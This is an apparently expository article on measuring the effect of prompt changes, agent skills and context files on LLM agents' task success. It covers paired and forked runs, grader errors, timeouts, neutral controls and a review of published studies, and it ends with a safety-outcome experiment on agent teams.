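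Suppose an agent passes a task half the time. When a warning is due, half of its runs are on track and have a 90% chance of passing, while the other half have gone wrong and have a 10% chance. If the warning has no effect, two complete runs will still end differently 50% of the time, but two branches forked from the same run at the warning will do so only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The evaluator therefore needs about a third as many pairs for the same precision. Forking has no such benefit if all the randomness that affects the outcome comes after the fork.

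Runs in which the harness never intervenes don't need a second branch, because the correction can't have changed them. To get the effect over all runs, the evaluator multiplies the average effect per fork by the share of runs that reach an intervention. This assumes one intervention per run. If the harness intervenes repeatedly, the forks need to allow later interventions too.

Forking doesn't remove the randomness in the continuation, and fixing the random seed may not either. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, cut mathematics answers at uncertain words and continued them to estimate whether the word chosen there had helped or hurt. Two identical batches of continuations, with the same seeds, disagreed on 9% to 23% of these estimates. The disagreement disappeared with software that makes the model's arithmetic independent of other requests on the server. But the branches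 of a real comparison receive different text, so an evaluator still can't attribute a difference between single continuations to the warning's content.

The remedy is to continue each branch several times. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares distributions of outcomes in this way to find the step that caused a failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored saved states of robot runs and continued each one 4 to 16 times. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of one policy's 66 failed runs contained a state from which simply continuing would succeed at least half the time. With a scripted recovery movement, 33 did.

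If an evaluator can run only single continuations, they can still be useful if the options differ enough. Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their continuations five times and found that the best option changed for only 4.2% of the starting points in ALFWorld and 8.3% in a second environment.

The copy also has to be complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Runs from copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which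 calls failed.

Such an error affects both branches equally, so comparing them is still fair, but both may differ from what would have happened in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unedited copy with the live run. Final grades are too crude for this check, since none differed in their test.

### Refreshing an outdated observation

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used forks to study agents that receive outdated information. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, worked on ALFWorld tasks and always chose the most likely next token. A quarter of the way through a run, the harness either showed the agent the correct observation, replaced it with one from one or two actions earlier, or removed it. One branch then continued unchanged, while the other received a refresh, an extra "look" action whose result the harness added to the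 agent's context.

On 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after a correct observation produced 2 repairs and 6 regressions. After an observation that was two actions old, it produced 17 repairs and 10 regressions. The net effects, −4 and +7, could both be due to chance, though their difference suggests that a refresh is more useful when the observation is out of date.

The benefit may have little to do with the new information. In a separate test on 65 tasks with outdated observations, the full refresh repaired ten. A version that took the same action but hid the result from the agent repaired eight of those ten and one other. The full refresh was ahead by 3 points (interval −5 to 11). Perhaps an extra step is enough to move the agent off a failing path, but asking it to reconsider its plan had almost no effect in the same situation.

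Xiao and colleagues then trained a system on 93 tasks to decide when to refresh. It estimates the probability that the last observation was faulty and the probability of success with and without a refresh. They tested it on 75 other tasks, each under the four observation conditions, for 300 episodes.

| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with selective refresh | Repairs | Regressions |
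|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0 | 0 |
| One action old | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions old | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1 | 0 |
| **All** | 70.33% | 73.33% | 11 | 2 |

The overall gain of 3 points has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.7, calculated with each task's four episodes kept together. The test tasks played no part in training, so the result passes a check that the selective-use rules on SkillsBench failed. But the size of the gain depends on the artificial mix of conditions, because three-quarters of the episodes contained a deliberate error and the system never stepped in when observations were correct. If 5% of an agent's runs had an observation two actions out of date and the rest had only correct ones, the expected gain would be about half a point.

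It is also unclear whether predicting the outcome of a refresh is better than only detecting a faulty observation. A simpler rule that only detected faulty observations, tuned to intervene about as often, gained 2 points, with six repairs and no regressions. The difference between the two methods was 1 point, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.7.

The system multiplies its two success probabilities as if the branches were independent, then counts a possible regression twice as heavily as a possible repair. As in Gelman and Mikhaeil's Russian roulette example, this scoring can lead the system to withhold a refresh that would make success more likely.

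### Local recovery and task success

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested guidance for problems that arose naturally. Their system, Sentry, monitors an agent for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that its observations don't support. It then adds a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries to the agent's context. Ten steps later, a verifier that doesn't see the task's grade judges local recovery, meaning whether the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and resumed useful work.

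Ji and colleagues forked 200 runs on shopping, app, web and coding tasks at the moment of such guidance, and allowed no further interventions in either branch.

| Outcome of 200 forks | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recovered locally | 121 forks, or 60.5% | 67 forks, or 33.5% |
| Agent recovered here but not in the other branch | 66 | 12 |
| Final score was better than in the other branch | 74 | 25 |

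The final scores were tied in the other 101 forks. If the forks were independent, a split of 74 gains and 25 losses would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the guidance almost certainly improved results on these tasks. Some of the gains and losses are probably chance, because the agent sampled its words at random (temperature 0.7). Ji and colleagues didn't measure how often two unguided branches would end differently.

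Interpreting the recovery rate requires the unguided branch, because 55 of the 121 runs that recovered with guidance also recovered without it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps.

Local recovery is weaker evidence than a higher final score. In Sentry, the verifier and the agent are the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Human reviewers agreed with the recovery verdict in 81.8% of the 99 cases they checked. An agent can also fix one error and fail because of another. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The tasks in these groups may differ in difficulty, but partial recovery clearly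 can't be used as a measure of task success.

Guidance can lose its benefits when given at the wrong time. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help, so that Sentry gave guidance at every scheduled point, the average reward on the shopping tasks fell to 0.136. The agent scored 0.170 with no help and 0.468 with the complete system, which also prompts the agent to correct invalid actions.

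*Wink* (2026) reports a much higher recovery rate for a system that corrects coding agents in live use. A language model read the 15 steps after each correction and judged that the agent had recovered from 4,723 of 5,194 misbehaviours, or 90.93%. All of these cases come from users who had the system switched on, so the figure includes recoveries that would have happened without a correction. The experiment also had a control group that received no corrections. Running the detector silently on that group and judging the next 15 steps in the same way would show how many of the recoveries were due to the system.

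## Making sure the prompt change caused the difference

A significance test can show that a difference is too large to be chance, but not that the new prompt produced it. If the two arms also differ in another way, adding tasks and runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't separate the prompt's effect from the effect of the other difference.

### Grader errors and hidden rules

In the spreadsheet half of Tank and Nama's skill study, the grader recalculated each workbook with a program that lacked some newer Excel functions. One task asked for a list of the entries that begin with "PK". Without skills, GPT-5.4-mini used older functions, and the grader accepted all nine cells. With Anthropic's library, the model used AGGREGATE, which the program read as empty, so the grader accepted none of the nine. A full spreadsheet engine produced the right value in every cell, but the study's counts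 include this task as a regression.

Tank and Nama recalculated 663 failed workbooks that had formulas in the graded cells, all from the runs with skills, and found that 226 were correct. GPT-5.4-mini had written 134 of these, MiniMax 50 and Sonnet 42. For GPT-5.4-mini with Anthropic's library, the correction raises the pass rate from 67.6% to 78.6%.

A grading correction has to cover both arms before it can change the estimate of the net effect. The published corrections cover only the runs with skills, so subtracting the no-skill pass rate of 65.8% to get a gain of nearly 13 points compares corrected grades with uncorrected ones. If the grader rejected just as many correct formulas in the no-skill run, the gain is still 1.8 points.

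A grader can also favour the intervention arm if it enforces a rule that the new text states but the task description omits. Zhang and Long found three such tasks in SkillsBench by comparing the task descriptions, reference solutions, graders and skills in its source code.

| Task | Rule missing from the task description | Score without skills | Score with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| earthquake-plate-calculation | Distances must match one particular map projection to within 10 metres | 3.8% | 71.2% |
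| protein-expression-analysis | The workbook must contain the saved results of its formulas | 9.3% | 79.6% |
| flood-risk-analysis | A flood day is one whose highest water level reaches the US National Weather Service's minor flood stage | 1.5% | 69.7% |

Tests with the official grader confirmed the earthquake and protein cases, using outputs that differed only in whether they followed the missing rule. In the earthquake task, three ways of calculating the same distance gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km, and only 3,878 km passed. In the protein task, two workbooks had the same 143 formulas, but the one with saved results passed all six tests and the other passed three. The evidence for the flood task comes only from reading the code.

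These tasks account for 4% of the cells and 17% of the summed gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills also teach useful procedures, so the missing rules may explain only part of the gain on these tasks. To find out how much, an evaluator would have to add each rule to the task description in both arms and run the agents again. Zhang and Long published reworded descriptions for this purpose. A gain from knowing the grader's rules should count when a company is testing a skill it wrote to teach an agent its house rules, but not in a benchmark of general procedures.

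Some scoring systems include points that the baseline arm can't earn. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for testing skills, which averages six scores. One score depends partly on whether the agent read the skill's main file, which the baseline arm doesn't have. The average gain was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.18 using only the two scores meant to measure outcomes. One of those two also includes a question about whether the agent identified the correct skill.

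Faulty tasks are common enough to check for. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' ranking. Two prompts for the same agent usually differ by much less than two agents do, so a stable ranking of agents is weak evidence that faulty tasks won't distort a comparison of prompts.

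When checking for grader errors by hand, the reviewer should look at failures from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. If the reviewer checks only the regressions, correcting any wrongly failed run raises the net effect, while similar errors in the baseline arm go unnoticed.

### Checking what the baseline agent read

A run labeled "no skill" can still contain skills. SkillsBench's maintainers extracted the opening system prompts of 190 runs in the OpenHands harness, which has 48 built-in skills. According to Zhang and Long, the built-in skills appeared in 155 of the 184 runs with added skills and in 4 of the 6 without. In many runs, the benchmark therefore tested the effect of adding one to seven skills to a list of 48. Six baseline runs are too few to show how often baselines listed the built-in skills. But 29 runs with added skills did not list them, and if their baselines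 did, those comparisons measured the combined effect of adding some skills and removing others.

Other skills can be present during the comparison if they are the same in both arms. Kevin and colleagues deliberately include them and withhold only the skill under test. They argue that a baseline with no skills inflates the gain, because the gain attributed to the skill's content then includes the benefit of having any skill to find. Their system can test a skill alone and alongside a fixed set of others. The difference between the two gains shows how much of the gain depends on the agent choosing the right skill from several. For a decision about a product, the most useful baseline contains whatever its users already have installed.

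For a baseline without a skill, removing the skill is better than telling the agent not to use it. The baseline in *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) leaves the skill installed and warns the agent that opening any skill file fails the experiment, even if the agent solves the task. The measured difference then includes any effect of the warning, which is why the paper prints the warning in full.

The simplest safeguard is to save the complete prompt of every run and compare the arms line by line to check that only the intended text differs.

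### Runs without a score

Some runs end without a grade because the agent times out or a service fails. Suppose an evaluator tests a new prompt on 100 tasks and finds 14 repairs and 4 regressions among the pairs in which both runs were graded. In another 8 pairs, the run with the new prompt timed out. The baseline had passed 5 of those tasks and failed 3.

| Timeouts | Repairs | Regressions | Net effect | p-value |
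|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 14 | 4 | +10 | 0.031 |
| Counted as failures | 14 | 9 | +5 | 0.40 |

If the new prompt makes the agent slower, the resulting timeouts are part of its effect, and excluding them from the analysis hides the harm. A timeout should count as a failure whenever a user with the same time limit would have received no result.

Zhang and Long counted 1,013 ungraded timeouts as failures. Of 387 comparable timeouts that were graded, 385 scored zero. Dropping the ungraded timeouts would not have changed the study's main conclusions, but it would have reduced the number of cells with a loss from 206 to 169 and moved the average effect by more than 5 points on 20 tasks. It would also have made skills look like a cause of timeouts, because the timeout rates would have changed from 23.6% with skills and 24.1% without to 9.0% and 7.1%.

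An outage is different because it reveals nothing about the prompt. The evaluator can repeat or drop the whole pair, but the rule for doing so must not depend on which arm failed or how the other run ended. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated a biased rule by dropping some of the tasks that a useless skill had lost, as if the harness had crashed. Dropping 5% of these losses raised the false-alarm rate of a paired t-test from 5.1% to 6.4%, and dropping 20% raised it to 13.5%.

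In one of their live tests, rate limits removed 230 of 294 pairs. They argue that this slowed the test but did not bias the result, because the errors occurred before the model answered and affected both arms alike.

A small number of missing tasks can matter when the expected gain is small. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated two models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the benchmark, enough to reverse a gain of a few points.

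More generous time and resource limits also help. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with far more time, computing power and memory than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. An evaluator whose users face a real deadline should keep that deadline instead.

### Final comparisons on fresh tasks

Tank and Nama's tools wrote skills from the agents' failures on the same tasks they later used for testing. The test results can therefore overstate how much the skills would help on new tasks. A skill may contain details that help only with the tasks it was based on, and a developer who tries several versions will tend to keep one that scored well by chance.

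Chettupalli and Dingari tested an extreme case of the first problem. They used a program that generates questions about server logs, and wrote a skill containing the answers to 300 public examples. They tested the skill on new questions, generated from a random seed that did not exist when they registered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12 of 191 questions with the skill and 12 without it. On the public examples, Haiku could have looked up the answers. Another skill, which explained the conventions used in the logs, did help on new questions, and Haiku passed all 28 with it and none without it.

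Fresh tasks don't solve the second problem if the developer can keep trying. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a useless skill had a 12.7% chance of passing at least one of five tests and a 42.4% chance of passing at least one of 20, even though every test used new tasks and had a false-alarm rate below 5%. To fix this, they divide the 5% limit among all attempts, with 2.2% for the first, 0.7% for the second and less for each later one. This lowered the useless skill's chance of passing within 20 attempts to 2.4%.

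Developers should write and choose the prompt using one set of tasks, freeze the prompt, and then run the final comparison once on a different set. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* did this and found that the early lead from its prompt change did not hold up.

Writing the test tasks after reading the new prompt can also bias the comparison. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, avoided this by fixing all 56 tasks and their correct outputs before generating the skills.

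### Offering a text and using it

Comparing runs with and without a skill measures the effect of offering the skill, whether or not the agent opens its body. A developer needs to know this effect before installing the skill, but the comparison does not show whether the description or the body caused it.

In Tank and Nama's study, GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on almost all of the document questions but on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks. It therefore made nearly all of its 28 to 30 spreadsheet repairs per library without reading a skill's body. Chance could account for most of these repairs, because the same comparisons had 23 to 27 regressions, although Tank and Nama take the repairs as evidence that descriptions alone can help.

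Tank and Nama recommend three arms: no skills, descriptions only, and descriptions plus bodies. The difference between the first two arms is the effect of the descriptions, and the difference between the last two is the effect of making the bodies available. Comparing the runs in which the agent opened the skill with those in which it didn't would not show the skill's effect, because the agent chooses when to open it. If it opens the skill mainly on hard tasks, those runs will pass less often even if the skill helps.

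*MedSkill-E²* (2026) compares the last two arms for medical skills. On its test of skill use, the agent's accuracy was 92% (80 of 87) with complete skills and 51% (44 of 87) when it could see only the descriptions. The bodies clearly mattered, but measuring the effect of the descriptions would require an arm without skills. One weakness of the descriptions-only arm is that the agent may waste steps looking for instructions it can't open.

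*SkillBuffBench* (2026) tests an agent in three arms: without skills, with skills that a person selected for the task, and with a library from which it has to choose. If the selected skills help but the library doesn't, the agent is having trouble finding the right skill, and the developer should probably rewrite the skills' descriptions before their bodies.

### Neutral text as a control

Adding text to a prompt makes it longer and may change how the model approaches the task, whatever the text recommends. An evaluator can separate these effects from the effect of the advice by adding another set of runs, using text of the same length and format but with no relevant advice.

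Huang did this for four skills on data preparation, database queries, statistics and reporting. The control was a guide to setting up office supplies that had the same headings and wrapper as the skill and was within 1% of its length in tokens. Across nine model configurations, models passed 68.3% of tasks without a skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with the office guide. The pass rate was 0.6 points higher with the relevant skill than with the office guide (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), so the skill's content had little or no benefit. The tested models answered in a single response, and a model wrote the skills without human editing, so the result may not apply to agents with expert-written skills.

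*SkillCenter* (2026) compared skills found by keyword search with three irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. Skills chosen to match the task helped decisively only when the model lacked the knowledge they contained.

A control text can have an effect of its own. Chettupalli and Dingari compared a published skill on the Associated Press's news style with general advice on news writing, which stated none of the rules the grader checked. Haiku still passed 9 of 44 tasks with the general advice and 1 without it. A second model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, passed 8 of 68 tasks with the advice and none without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice reminded the models of conventions they already knew.

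They also wrote a deliberately harmful skill with false shortcuts for mathematics problems. It lowered Haiku's pass rate but raised Nemotron's by 5.7 points over 600 problems, though the increase was not statistically significant. Nemotron hit its length limit in 35% of answers without the skill and 1% with it, so the wrong advice may have helped by making the model stop sooner.

A control on an unrelated subject avoids giving such hints but may distract the model. Either kind of control needs to be compared with the plain baseline as well as with the new text. Otherwise, a skill could appear to help only because the control made the agent perform worse.

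### Running both arms together

Hosted models and agents can change between two experiments. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, and restored it on April 7. A developer who relied on the default and ran the baseline on April 6 and a new prompt on April 8 would have credited the prompt with the effect of the extra reasoning. Keeping the settings constant does not prevent every such change. Anthropic also reports a bug, present from March 26 to April 10, that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025.

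Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a comparison between a useless skill and a baseline recorded before a model update. The update was large enough to raise a pass probability of 50% to 62%. A paired t-test then wrongly showed the skill to be helpful 65% of the time, and repeating the test after every task raised this to 99%. When both arms ran together and an even larger change happened partway through, the t-test gave false alarms only 4.9% of the time.

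Rerunning the baseline later is a weaker remedy. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) collected its baseline in April and May and tested its changed prompts in June. A full rerun of the baseline on 164 programming problems in August showed no significant difference from the original baseline. This is evidence against a large, lasting change in baseline performance, but it can't rule out a temporary one in June.

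An unchanged model may receive a different prompt the next day because some software automatically inserts the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models in a setup where reruns with the same date gave identical output. Moving the date by one day typically changed whether the answer was correct on 4.3% of questions. Most of these changes cancelled out, but overall accuracy typically differed by 2.3 points between two dates in 2024–2026. None of the eleven evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default.

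The evaluator interleaves the arms by running the old and new prompts close together in time for each task, in random order and in separate fresh environments. A change in the service then affects both arms about equally. The order is randomized because the first run may leave something behind that affects the second, such as a cached result or a changed test website.

### A protocol to fix before the first run

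Many of these choices can turn a null result into a positive one if the evaluator makes them after seeing the data. Chettupalli and Dingari publish a digital fingerprint of each skill and its test plan so that outsiders can check that neither changed later. For an internal test, a dated document is enough. It should cover the following steps:

1. Freeze the new text, model version, harness version, settings and any date in the prompt.
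2. Choose tasks that nobody used to write or select the text. Set their number, and the number of runs per task, from the smallest gain that would justify the change.
3. List everything the agent can read in each arm, and compare saved prompts from a few trial runs.
4. Test the grader on correct answers in several forms. Put every rule it enforces into the task description, unless the new text is meant to teach that rule.
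5. Count timeouts as failures. After an outage, repeat both runs of the pair, whichever arm failed, and record how often this happens.
6. Interleave the arms in random order, with a fresh environment for each run.
7. Name one main comparison, its statistical test and the point at which the experiment stops. Treat any arms with neutral text or descriptions only as secondary.
8. Have someone who can't see the arm review doubtful grades, and apply every correction to both arms.
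9. Keep the result of every run, and report repairs, regressions and missing runs alongside the net effect and its confidence interval.

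## What with-and-without studies have found

Published estimates of how much a prompt change affects task success range from a slight loss to a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Four studies from 2026 cover that range. Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri (*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*) tested context files in separate studies. Han and colleagues tested public skills on their SWE-Skills-Bench. *SkillsBench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, tested expert-curated skills on the benchmark that Zhang and Long later reanalysed.

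| Study and text added | Tasks | Agents | Runs per task and arm | Net effect | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated context files | 300 (SWE-bench Lite) | 4 | 1 | −0.5 points | about 4 points |
| The same, on CTXBench | 138 | 4 | 1 | −2 | about 5 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' context files | 138 (CTXBench) | 4 | 1 | +2.4 | about 5 |
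| Khatri, developers' context files | 15 and 17 | 2 | 3 | +2.2 and −2.0 | over 30 |
| Han and colleagues, 98 public skills | 980 | 4 | 1 | +0.3 | about 1 |
| Li and colleagues, expert-curated skills | 87 | 18 | 3 | +16.6 | about 7 |

Khatri's figure in the last column comes from simulations. The other figures in that column are rough estimates from the published results, for all agents combined. Most were calculated as if different agents' results on the same task were independent, which makes the studies look somewhat more sensitive than they were.

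### Context files

Gloaguen and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini) in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. These are the pass rates on CTXBench, the only one of their two task sets whose repositories had files written by developers:

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
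| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Judging by the p-values, about one pair in five changed outcome on CTXBench. At that rate, a comparison of one agent on 138 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, and every difference in the table is smaller than that.

Across all four agents, the gain from developers' files was 2.4 points (p = 0.21), which implies a 95% interval from about −1 to +6 points. The researchers conclude that context files don't improve performance, but these data are also consistent with a gain of 5 points from developers' files. The interval would be wider for files in other repositories, because the tasks came from only 12 repositories.

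Pass rates were higher with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives this advantage as 7%, but that is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is about 4 percentage points. This comparison was one of four, and the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and searched more of the code. But the overviews in most generated files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. One likely reason is that the repositories already had documentation. When the researchers deleted it and retested three of the agents, generated files raised performance by 2.7% on average and did better than developers' files. That gain is small enough to be chance, but the explanation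 is plausible because a summary adds little when the agent can read the original documents.

Khatri compared three conditions: no context file, the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could consult. With the full file, Claude Code passed one more run out of 45 than without it, and Codex passed one fewer out of 51. Khatri used equivalence testing to put the difference between any two conditions below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

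These bounds seem to conflict with Khatri's simulations, in which this design would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The bounds are narrow because most of the tasks either always passed or always failed, regardless of what the agent had read. Resampling such tasks gives nearly the same answer each time, but a new set of 15 could contain more tasks whose outcome a file can change in either direction. Khatri therefore presents the bounds as descriptive and estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also states that extra repeats barely help, although in the same simulations, going from three to ten repeats raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

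Khatri read the attempts that failed only a few tests and found none that a fact about the repository would obviously have fixed. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In 36 further runs on two such tasks, neither the context file nor the wiki improved either agent's results.

The borderline tasks also differed between the two agents. Of the 15 tasks that both attempted, six had mixed results for exactly one agent. A task set that is informative for one agent can therefore be nearly useless for another, and Khatri suggests this could explain why earlier studies of context files disagreed.

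An instruction file can still have a large effect when its content is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a 320-run experiment by Xu and Wu. Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the prompt included a one-sentence fix. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

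### Skills from a public marketplace

Han and colleagues scored each run by the share of automated checks it passed. Over 3,920 pairs, the average score was 76.6% without a skill and 76.9% with one. Unlike the context-file studies, this one was large enough for a small average difference to be informative. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference at about 1 percentage point.

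The results for single skills are much less informative, because a comparison on ten tasks can typically detect only effects of around 10 points or more. Six skills had statistically significant effects (four helpful, two harmful), but chance alone could produce five on average, and six or more up to 37% of the time, so the count is not evidence that any of the effects is real.

The study also tested each skill separately under each of its four combinations of agent and model. Only six of the 392 tests were significant, far fewer than the 20 false positives that a 5% error rate would allow. The sign-flip test needs at least six nonzero differences to reach significance, but a typical skill had only about three because the two runs scored the same in 69% of pairs.

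The records make some of the effects more believable. The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for Viper, a library that manages program settings. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of 40 without it. Agents that didn't use Viper often wrote their own code to load settings, which passed their own tests but failed the grader's.

Another skill, for automated build workflows, shows how relevant text can do harm. One task asked for four files in a directory called "ci", but the skill's template for this kind of file named a different directory. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. With the skill, it put the files in the directory named in the template and failed 14 of the checks.

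Han and colleagues consider misplaced output a recurring sign of harm. In 118 pairs, the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of these, the grader found the agent's output missing or misplaced in the run with the skill, but never in the run without it. The absence of this problem in runs without the skill is nearly automatic, because the score can't drop by 50 points unless the run without the skill passed at least half the checks. A fairer comparison would count missing files in all runs, with and without the skill.

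### Expert-curated skills

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each on 87 tasks three times per arm, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The average gain is too large to be due to chance, and in their audit, Zhang and Long attributed only a small part of it to rules missing from task descriptions.

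Gains for individual combinations are less certain. The published confidence intervals treat all 261 runs in an arm as independent, although they are three runs of each of 87 tasks. With so few tasks, the smallest detectable effect for one combination is probably around 10 points. The smallest measured gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the true effect there could easily be zero.

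### Why the skill studies disagree

Subject matter explains little of the gap between +0.3 and +16.6 points. Software engineering was one of the areas that gained least in SkillsBench, but its 16 tasks still gained 11.6 points.

Baseline headroom explains somewhat more. An agent that already scores 76.6% can gain at most 23.4 points, while one at 33.9% can gain 66.1. Li and colleagues calculate that skills closed 25.5% of the remaining gap on average. The skills in SWE-Skills-Bench would have added about 6 points if they had closed the same share, but they added only 0.3. This comparison is approximate because one study gives partial credit and the other doesn't. More headroom also doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest baseline in SkillsBench, 16.0%, and gained the least, perhaps because a weak model can't carry out the procedures it reads.

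Task screening probably matters most. Contributors submitted 400 tasks to SkillsBench, and reviewers tried candidates with and without the skills. They rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. This is reasonable for a benchmark of how well agents use skills, but the average gain therefore describes tasks for which a useful skill is known to exist. SWE-Skills-Bench had no such filter. A model read each skill and wrote ten requirements to exercise it, so the tasks matched the skills by subject, but the agents often did not need the skills' guidance.

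The quality of the skills differed too. Li and colleagues took theirs from the top quarter on a 12-point quality scale. These averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, so the researchers call their result an optimistic scenario. Agents that had to write their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below the baseline on three combinations, while the curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same three. Bad advice explains only part of the drop, because in 10 of 12 audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the agent never looked at the skills written for it.

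The value of a skill also depends on what the agent does without it. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41.3 points. This agent installed the tools needed to run the project's tests on four of ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it. The other three combinations of agent and model did so on nine or ten tasks without the skill, and the skill had no consistent effect on these combinations.

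Han and colleagues also found that the estimated effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign when Kimi-K2.6 moved from Codex to Claude Code, and that effects under different combinations were almost uncorrelated. But if most skills have no effect, the estimates are mainly noise, which would also change sign often and be uncorrelated. The Vitest case is stronger evidence that agents differ, because the records show what changed.

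Tank and Nama's average gain of about 5 points falls between the two extremes. The tools that wrote their skills had been given the agents' failures on the same tasks, but experts had not selected the skills.

### Cost as a second outcome

A prompt change can affect a run's cost even if it doesn't change the result. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. All three cost increases were statistically significant, but the changes in pass rate were not.

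Dividing the extra cost per task by the gain in success rate gives the cost of each additional solved task. On CTXBench, the four agents cost an average of 46 cents per task without a context file and about 55 cents with the developers' file. If the true gain is 2.4 points, each additional solved task costs about $3.60, compared with 77 cents per solved task at baseline. If the true gain is 6 points, the top of the interval, each costs about $1.40, and if it is zero, the extra spending yields no additional solved tasks.

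Cost also shows which part of a text an agent responds to. Removing the section on testing from the generated files lowered GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench from 47 to 37 cents per task (p = 0.023). Its pass rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference well within chance.

The right instruction can save work instead. One of Khatri's repositories had a context file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri found the pattern only after looking through the results. In another repository, attempts took slightly longer with context.

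### Safe conduct as the outcome

The same design can test whether a text makes agents behave more safely. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of nine agents, one manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

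The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and no program could catch 95% of them while staying within the budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the cases.

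In the baseline arm, the manager divided the work among the coders. In one intervention arm, the prompt also told the manager to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The researchers ran each arm about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

| Model | Change in safety score, sepsis | Change in safety score, news recommender |
|---|---|---|
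| Mythos Preview | +78.9 points | +4.9 points |
| Opus 4.6 | +37.6 | +7.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | +23.1 | +7.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +15.9 | −0.2 |
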